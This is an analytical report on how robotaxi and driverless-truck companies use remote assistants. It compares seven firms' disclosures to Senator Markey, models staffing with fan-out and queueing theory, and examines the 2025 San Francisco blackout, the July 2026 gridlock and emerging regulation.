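The decision is harder still because severe crashes are rare. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents with the automation on. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and two were vandalism. Little in that record suggested that the software could fail to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or up to 560,000 miles. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an illustrative round figure), a company's cars would need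 to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. They would have to do so without a supervisor and with largely unchanged software.

Companies can limit the danger by removing safety drivers first where an undetected failure would do little harm, such as on slow streets. A robotaxi that bumps into something at 5 mph will rarely injure anyone. But a million miles on slow streets would provide little evidence of how often the same car would overlook a pedestrian at 45 mph.

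## What companies disclose about remote assistance

A vehicle without a safety driver may depend on help from someone a thousand miles away, and most of what outsiders know about that person's work comes from the companies. In February 2026, US Senator Markey sent 14 questions about this work to seven companies (Markey, 2026). Aurora runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox run or develop driverless passenger vehicles. He asked who helps the vehicles, how long an answer takes and what happens when the connection fails. All seven companies replied, but none disclosed how often its vehicles request help.

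### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. If the software can't determine which lane the cones close, it may send the question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car may send a question even when it is confident enough to proceed without an answer. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they request help, and they send a proposed plan with the request.

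Waymo sends each request to any free assistant certified for that type of request, and doesn't assign assistants to particular cars. Some requests only involve checking whether a car is clean or empty, while others involve finding a way round an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of requests and can connect only to a car that the software assigns to them.

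Waymo's assistants see live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Comparing the two could expose a perception error, such as a cone that is visible in the video but missing from the 3D picture. Zoox's assistants also see the robotaxi's planned actions. This may make them too ready to approve the plan, since similar displays raised the trust of drivers in a simulator but not their awareness.

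The assistant then answers by marking the closed lane. Waymo's assistants can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

The car keeps sensing the road while it waits for a remote assistant's answer, and its software determines whether to follow that answer. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. May Mobility's vehicles can also reject or adjust a suggestion, or delay acting on it.

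Waymo's cars resolve most of the questions they send to remote assistants before anyone answers, sometimes because the scene changes. A car that is still stuck may stay stopped until a field crew drives it away.

The car's own check on a remote assistant's answer works best when following the answer would send the car into something its sensors can detect, such as a cyclist. The check is weaker when the question concerns something the software cannot judge, because software that could verify the answer would have little need to ask. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) challenges the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, citing the Austin school bus case, in which a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer.

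How much this matters depends on the number of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that assistants answer 1% of requests wrongly and the cars reject 90% of the wrong answers. The cars would then act on one wrong answer per 1,000 requests. That is one a day for a fleet that sends 1,000 requests a day, and 100 a day for a fleet that sends 100,000.

### Seven companies compared

The companies describe similar procedures, but they differ in how much their remote staff can do to the vehicle.

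| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does if the connection fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
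| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advise and propose paths; move a stopped car at 2 mph with a tool so far used only in training | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |

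The next table covers the remote assistance staff and their connection to the vehicles. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Most of these figures come from answers to follow-up questions by the senator's staff.

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way latency | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not stated | 12 hours, day or night |
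| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not stated | 7½ hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | 9 hours |
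| Zoox | United States, several centres | 333 ms at worst | Not stated |

Aurora's shifts are the longest. Its assistants alternate between three and four working days a week and must leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Each request alerts remote assistants that there is something to look at, so their problem differs somewhat from that of the volunteers who watched Mackworth's clock. Ordinary tiredness seems the greater risk, especially near the end of a 12-hour night. None of the companies published error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders cannot tell whether Aurora's schedule leads to more wrong answers than May Mobility's.

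Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. The senator's office objects that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of American traffic law. An assistant needs little of that knowledge to see that a car is empty, but quite a lot to suggest a path through a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. Waymo says that its American team handles the most complex tasks, and that assistants must pass a test for each type of request before answering it live.

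### Advice and control

Other companies say their remote staff never drive, but Tesla allows its assistants to take direct control after every other option has failed, for instance to move a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car will not exceed 10 mph under their control. Elsewhere in its letter, however, Tesla states that direct control must begin from a standstill.

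At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the assistant takes another second to react to a pedestrian on the video, the car travels a further 4.5 metres before the brakes come on. Tesla told the senator that it limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection first. It did not say whether the car would still brake by itself for the pedestrian.

Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, although the assistant seems to have more influence over the car's movement than when proposing a path.

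Critics doubt that the boundary between advice and control is as clear as the companies suggest. Markey wrote that giving a vehicle specific instructions can be hard to distinguish from operating it. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that someone without an accelerator can still be a driver, since a single additional input may be enough to make them one. On this view, a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then return to Level 4.

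That argument does not fit SAE International's definitions well. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and respond to whatever happens, whereas a Waymo car is supposed to keep doing both itself while it waits for the assistant. Koopman's description would fit if the car in practice relied on the assistant to notice a hazard. SAE's definitions do not settle whether a court would treat the assistant as a driver, because traffic law need not follow an engineering standard.

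### Latency and total response time

The senator warned in a letter that a remote assistant may be looking at an out-of-date picture, and cited research in which a latency of 300 milliseconds impaired driving performance. That research was on remote driving, where a person has to correct the steering continuously. In a later report, the senator acknowledged that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

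For assistance, total response time matters more than signal delay alone. It includes sending the request, waiting for a free assistant, the assistant's time to look and decide, and returning the answer. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds". If it is 10 seconds, signal delay accounts for 0.3 seconds with an assistant in Arizona and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second would move 50 metres while the car waited, and the 0.2-second difference between the two locations would account for 1 metre of that.

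An answer can therefore be out of date even over a perfect connection, so the car has to check the road again before it acts. Zoox makes this argument in its letter and claims that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicted with what was in front of it. An extra fifth of a second does little harm if that check works. If the check fails, outdated answers would remain a problem even with every assistant in the United States.

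The senator's office also argues that Waymo's own figures, which show latency two thirds higher from abroad, undermine the company's claim that distance matters less than network quality. Waymo replies that its two American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both can be true, because a signal crossing the Pacific travels much further than one crossing the Midwest.

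Latency is a stronger objection to Tesla's arrangement because its staff can drive the car, yet the company gave no latency figure. No company gave a worst-case total response time. An average of a few seconds could include some requests that waited for minutes, and those are the most likely to leave a car blocking a road.

### One assistant for every 43 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, a remote assistance ratio of about 1 to 43. No assistant watches 43 cars, and most of the time a car has no assistant, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 as overseeing the 3,000 robotaxis.

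The ratio is not a measure of workload either. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging, under repair or parked, and the 70 people include the team that handles collisions. The share of time for which an average assistant is busy is:

busy share = vehicles driving per assistant × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Waymo has published none of these three quantities, but its weekly mileage allows a rough estimate of the first. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. If they averaged 15 mph (an illustrative speed), about 1,600 cars were driving at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant.

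With 23 vehicles driving per assistant, one 30-second request per vehicle per hour would keep the assistant busy 19% of the time. At the same ratio, two one-minute requests per vehicle per hour would raise that to 77%. The assistant would usually be free when a new request arrived in the first case, but would often be helping another vehicle in the second.

Waymo's totals set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 4 million miles, that is at most 11 seconds a mile, or 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. At 15 mph a mile takes four minutes, so even if assistants never paused between requests, they could attend to a car for no more than about 4% of its driving time. This supports Waymo's claim that people in an office are not secretly driving its cars, but the totals don't show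 how far below 4% the true share might be.

Averages also don't show surges in requests for help, which occur when an event affects many cars at once. This happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area.

Other published ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Each Waymo assistant appears to serve more than twice as many cars, but most of that difference disappears if Cruise counted only cars on the road, because its figure should then be compared with the estimate of 23 for Waymo.

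China's transport ministry requires at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis, under trial guidelines from December 2023. If that rule applied to every vehicle in Waymo's fleet, the company would need 1,000 people on duty rather than 70. But the jobs may differ. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, and a person can drive only one car at a time. A low ratio of cars to staff may therefore reflect what the staff do rather than how often the cars need help.

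### Whether safety depends on the assistants

All seven companies say their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety requirements assume an assistant may not respond, "for whatever reason". Waymo said that requests for assistance are not meant to help its cars avoid collisions, because the cars do that themselves.

This is convincing for sudden hazards, since a car that must start braking within 3.4 seconds cannot wait for an answer. But Waymo also states that its assistants do not watch the cars to spot when to intervene. They can therefore raise *r* but not *w*, and offer no protection against silent failures.

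The claim is weaker when a vehicle does request help. A wrong answer can lead a car to do something it would not have done alone, so assistance can reduce safety as well as improve it. A car that stops because nobody has answered may also be unsafe, since it could be blocking a fire engine or standing in a fast lane.

Senator Markey's office argues that a vehicle designed to stop when it loses contact with its remote assistants depends on them. It does depend on them to finish the trip, but not necessarily to avoid a crash, provided that it can find a safe place to stop without advice. In asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) conceded that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and might provide an important safeguard.

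### The missing request rate

The companies had several reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote assistance. Waymo regards the figure as a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also considers the raw count unimportant because its cars resolve most requests on their own. May Mobility warned that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

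The second argument has some merit. A cautious car that requests help with every odd cone may be safer than one that drives on, so a high request rate can mean that the system reports more of its errors. If the public judged companies by raw request counts, companies would have a motive to make their cars request help less often.

But the senator had also asked in what share of sessions a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, which would exclude questions the car resolved alone. Combined with the share of answers that were wrong, it would let outsiders estimate how often cars act on bad advice. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and May Mobility searches its records for sessions that staff could have handled better, so both have at least some of the necessary data.

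Motional came closest to giving numbers, although it did not disclose its total number of remote interactions. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of these interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by about 89%. But the share would also have fallen if other kinds of request had become more common.

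Older public records don't provide the missing information. Markey cited a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo remote operator recalled having to intervene about 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. The two figures may measure different things, because a car can receive remote advice without turning off its automation.

The senator also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, which would include any role its assistants had played. Those reports do not cover wrong answers from assistants that caused no crash.

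### What the auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had independently audited its remote assistance programme over several months, and it offers the audit as evidence that the programme is sound. The auditors examined training and daily practice during a visit of several days, and considered whether the work met the definition of assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the AVSC's best practice on remote assistance. Waymo says no other driverless car company has completed such an audit.

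The audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself because outsiders watched the work, but its value depends on the standard the auditors used, which came from the industry. Aurora says it led the effort to write the definitions, and Markey complained that the document does not identify the risks that remote assistance could introduce. An assistant could also follow every procedure the auditors checked and still misread a video, and Waymo's announcement gives no error rate, response time or request rate.

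### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in 2026 that set training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. Only remote drivers need a dedicated permit, but assistants must hold a valid driving licence. Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

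Another California law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text. The law will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Its location rule does not cover remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Tesla's assistants would probably count as remote drivers if they took direct control of a car in California.

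An earlier draft would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, the same ratio as in China. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to the bill's "rigid, prescriptive rules" and preferred performance-based standards. The final law has no ratio but requires companies to have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every request for support, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect.

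Such a rule suits the problem better than a fixed ratio, since a fleet that seldom asks for help needs fewer people. But it is harder to enforce, because the law does not define "immediately". The records that companies must submit cover crashes, obstructions and the response times of field technicians, but not how long ordinary requests wait for an assistant.

Germany and Britain focus more on who is responsible. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's automation and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. This role resembles Motional's version of remote assistance, in which a person approves the car's plan. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Depending on how regulators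 interpret it, the duty to detect problems could require operators to do more than answer requests.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistants. When Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies, only Florida required remote operators to be in the country. Markey's office has promised a bill covering remote assistants' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

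Two other federal bills address the consequences of poor assistance more than the assistants themselves. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would require companies to report their mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services. Stoppages per mile would show how often the car, connection and assistant together fail to keep a vehicle moving, but not how often an assistant gave a wrong answer and the car drove on.

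## How many vehicles one remote assistant can serve

Waymo has about one remote assistant for every 43 vehicles, which could be more than enough or far too few, depending on how often the vehicles need help. One person can serve more than a hundred vehicles if each needs help every few hours, but only a handful if each needs it every few minutes. Demand can rise from the first level to the second within an afternoon, as it did for Waymo's San Francisco fleet on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left many of the city's traffic lights dark.

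### Fan-out

Robotics researchers studied this staffing problem before anyone ran a robotaxi service. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can run at the same time. It depends on how long a robot works acceptably without attention (the neglect time) and how long a person needs to get it going again (the interaction time). While one robot runs unaided, the person can attend to others, so:

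fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a vehicle drives for two hours between requests and each answer takes one minute. The fan-out is then 121. If the vehicle instead needs help after every four minutes of driving, the fan-out is 5.

These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that no two vehicles need help at once and that the person can switch between them instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding waiting time to the interaction time. A drone might wait behind other drones, while the operator worked out what it was doing, or because the operator hadn't noticed it needed help. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67% in their simulations, and failure to notice was the main cause. Capacity still fell by 36% when the drones were so automated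 that the operator only handled exceptions.

Robotaxi companies avoid much of that last kind of waiting because their vehicles request help themselves. The other two kinds remain, and if they add half a minute to each request, the fan-out falls from 121 to 81.

### Switching from one street to another

Waymo doesn't assign its assistants to particular cars, so nearly every request shows an assistant a street they weren't already watching. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how quickly people make sense of unfamiliar traffic in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* Thirty-four people watched 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road, then placed the surrounding cars on a plan from memory. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still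 improving at 20 seconds.

The research was about drivers who take over from automation, but looking at traffic on a monitor without having seen what came before is close to a remote assistant's job. An assistant can tell which lane some cones have closed from the layout alone. Deciding whether a car can safely enter a junction where the traffic lights are out may take 20 seconds or more, because the assistant also has to judge how fast the other traffic is approaching. An assistant may be tempted to answer sooner when requests are piling up.

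Workload also affects how many vehicles one operator can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets while doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines markedly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

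That threshold may not apply to robotaxis, because the Navy volunteers had to keep track of all their missiles at once, while an assistant deals with one car at a time. If a similar threshold does apply, *r* would start to fall before any queue formed, because busy assistants would give more wrong answers. A company could check this by comparing its assistants' error rates in busy and quiet hours.

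### Queues

Fan-out describes one person and a steady flow of work, while queueing theory, which call centres use to plan staffing, deals with teams and requests that arrive at random. The most useful result from queueing theory here is that a large team copes with random variation much better than a small one.

Suppose that answers take one minute on average and that a single assistant is busy 80% of the time. In the standard model, in which requests arrive independently and the length of answers varies randomly, the average wait is 4 minutes. If 70 assistants share one queue and are equally busy, the average wait is less than a second, because someone is nearly always free. When assistants are busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 minutes with one assistant and about 10 seconds with 70.

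Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to a whole country in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, which proposes a national remote support system modelled on air traffic control. They calculated that if a tenth of vehicles were driverless, one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers. Most drivers are on the road for only a small part of the day, so the operator would serve far fewer moving cars at once. If each driver drove for an hour a day, an average of about 620 would be driving at any time, which is still 14 times as many vehicles as Waymo has per assistant.

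Estimates on this scale are plausible only if requests are rare and mostly unrelated. The next illustrative example shows what happens when requests become frequent in a fleet of 800 vehicles with 70 assistants, assuming each answer takes one minute.

If each vehicle requests help every two hours, the fleet sends 6.7 requests a minute and keeps about 7 of the 70 assistants busy. Now suppose that something makes every vehicle request help after 4 minutes of driving. Answering without delay would take 160 assistants. The 70 on duty are all busy and complete 70 requests a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets an answer once every 800/70 = 11.4 minutes. It spends 4 of those minutes driving and 1 being helped, and waits for the rest:

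average wait = 800/70 − 4 − 1 = 6.4 minutes

| Driving time between requests | Assistants busy | Average wait | Vehicles waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15 minutes | 50 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 8 minutes | 70 | 2.4 minutes | 170 |
| 4 minutes | 70 | 6.4 minutes | 450 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 8.4 minutes | 590 |

Waiting increases abruptly as requests become more frequent. Hardly any vehicle has to wait even when requests become eight times as frequent, going from every two hours to every 15 minutes. When the interval drops below about 10.4 minutes, requests come in faster than the assistants can answer them. At 8 minutes, a fifth of the fleet is standing still. A company would get little warning from its average waiting time, although it would see the number of busy assistants climb.

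### The blackout of December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local electricity company. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The two filings give this sequence:

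| Time | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | First signals go dark; cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other units in | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
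| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car blocks it and delays its arrival by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit; at 5:53 they are still on hold | City |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day | City |

Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the other cars, 63 in all according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

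Waymo cautioned that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars may have been stuck in traffic or waiting behind a stopped vehicle. It also said that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The 1,593 stops therefore cannot all be treated as remote assistance failures, but the cars stood still for a total of at least 53 hours, excluding stops of less than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), a drivers' group that opposes Waymo's expansion, pointed out that much shorter stops can cause long tailbacks at a junction without working lights.

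The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved public transport, and one bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. The city believes its staff reported only some of the incidents because they were dealing with an emergency. It also concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city had records of at least four.

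The 40-minute ambulance delay is the most serious harm in either filing, but neither explains why that car had stopped. It may have been waiting for an assistant, since requests had surged shortly before. The car at the substation was probably not waiting for one, because it was already in the way more than two hours before the surge.

### Was it really a shortage of assistants?

In its first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo attributed the slow answers to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, said in Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", in which too many cars needed help at once, rather than a fault in the cars' software.

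The number of requests is probably not the whole explanation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if they had requested confirmation at every one, 70 assistants giving one-minute answers could have handled 7,000 requests in 100 minutes. Spread over 11 hours, the same requests would have kept only about 11 assistants busy.

A long queue could therefore have formed only if the requests were heavily concentrated, the answers took much longer than a minute, or far fewer than 70 people were available to give them. All three may have been true. Waymo's assistants were also serving its other cities, and some may not have been certified for this type of request. Cars may also have sent more than one request at the same junction. The Taxi Workers Alliance noted that Waymo had disclosed neither the number of requests nor the response times, which would help show which of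 these happened.

Another possibility, which Smith raised as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that the system for sorting and assigning requests coped badly. That can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the tenth car in a line is answered first, it still cannot move, and the assistant's time is wasted. By the time the cars ahead have gone, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to send another request. The queueing model leaves this out because it treats every vehicle as independent.

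Smith also questioned whether a car that waits in this way counts as Level 4. It does if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for help. But if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 may be the better description, because the car is depending on a person. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition does not resolve this question, and Smith has campaigned for the definition to include a minimum standard.

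### The other queue

Dispatchers who wanted a stopped car moved had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which had its own queue. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm they made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reported that at a hearing in March, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the delay with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

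The hotline had failed before under a much smaller load. In June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. So an extraordinary event was not the only cause of the December delays.

When the hotline is slow, the queue of vehicle requests does more harm. An assistant working through that queue may not know that one of the waiting cars is in front of an ambulance and should be dealt with first. People at the scene have to report this, and on 20 December much of that information was delayed because callers were on hold.

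### Waymo's remedies

Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director of product management, as saying that cars told of such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company also promised to keep a line of communication open throughout large events.

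In the illustrative fleet, 70 assistants serve 800 vehicles that each need help after 4 minutes, and the average wait is 6.4 minutes. Doubling the staff to 140 would reduce the wait to 0.7 minutes, but on a normal day 133 of the 140 would have nothing to do. Halving the time per answer would reduce it to 1.2 minutes. If the cars asked a quarter as often, every 16 minutes, the wait would practically vanish with the original 70 assistants.

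Reducing the number of requests is therefore a simple and effective remedy, but it has a drawback that waiting time does not measure. Waymo introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution", and some of them presumably stopped a car from crossing when it should not have. Without them, the car decides alone and flags fewer of its errors (a lower *d*), unless the software has become good enough not to make them. Waymo says that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. To weigh shorter waits against unflagged errors, outsiders would need to know how often assistants had answered "no".

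Waymo has been less specific about staff, and SFCTA reports that it declined to say at the hearing when it would increase its capacity. Missy Cummings, the engineer who worked on the drone and missile studies, later advised the US road safety regulator. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

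### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, less than seven months after the blackout, dozens of Waymo cars came to a standstill near the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge where crowds had gathered for fireworks. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor says the cars struggled even before the fireworks and then got stuck in travel lanes, trapping the city's shuttle buses behind them. More than 30 Waymo cars were stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

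*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". The traffic lights were working this time, but the bridge was closed. In a statement quoted by Gazetteer SF, the mayor put the crowd at more than 100,000. Waymo confirmed that some of the cars ran out of battery while stuck in traffic and had to be towed, but did not say how many.

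Accounts differ on how much Waymo's cars caused the jam and how much they were caught in it. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, reports that a line of stalled Waymo cars blocked a key connecting road. Uber told the city that two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less by 9 pm, and blamed Waymo's obstructions. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure shows only that traffic was slow. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo cars during major events, but he called them only one part of a "stew of bad things".

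Limits on remote assistance may also have played a part. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. He was speaking generally about how such fleets work, and Waymo blamed the traffic rather than its connections or staff.

Most of the December remedies had little bearing on the July disruption, so it does not show that they failed. A message about a regional power cut does not help a car boxed in by other traffic, and an alert for dark-signal requests should not go off when the signals are working. Waymo had fixed the cause of the first stoppage, but the next one had a different cause. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company's cars keep meeting situations for which they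 have no script as it expands to more cities.

When batteries die, the shortage also shifts from remote assistants to tow trucks. If ten tow crews each needed 45 minutes to recover a car (both figures are illustrative), they would need about five hours for a night with 63 recoveries, as in December. Ratios of vehicles to remote assistants don't count these crews.

### Other fleets

Waymo's competitors have had similar stoppages. *Wired* reported in 2022 that nearly 60 of Cruise's cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. More assistants would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars.

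On the evening of 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unknown nine days later. If Baidu was following China's one-to-three guideline, it had at least 33 people on duty for those 100 cars, but even this generous ratio evidently did not get everyone out quickly. Whatever stopped the cars may also have cut off the operators or left them with no way to restart the vehicles.

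### When vehicles need help together

In each of these events, a single cause affected many vehicles at once. Driverless cars are especially prone to this because a whole fleet runs the same software. Human drivers react to a dark traffic light in different ways, and independently of drivers on other streets, but two robotaxis with the same software and the same uncertainty are likely to stop for the same reason. Robotaxis can also stop each other. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, told KQED that the rest of the cars in a long line "turn into paperweights" when the first one doesn't know what to do.

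Large teams of remote assistants lose their economy of scale when one event makes many vehicles request help at once. In ordinary queueing models, where requests are independent, a service that doubles in size needs less than twice as many spare staff to absorb random peaks. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, by Daw, Hampshire and Pender, studies requests that arrive in groups and gives automated vehicles as one example. It finds that as the groups get larger, spare capacity has to grow in proportion to their size. If a blackout makes every car in a city request help, a fleet twice as large needs twice as many people in reserve.

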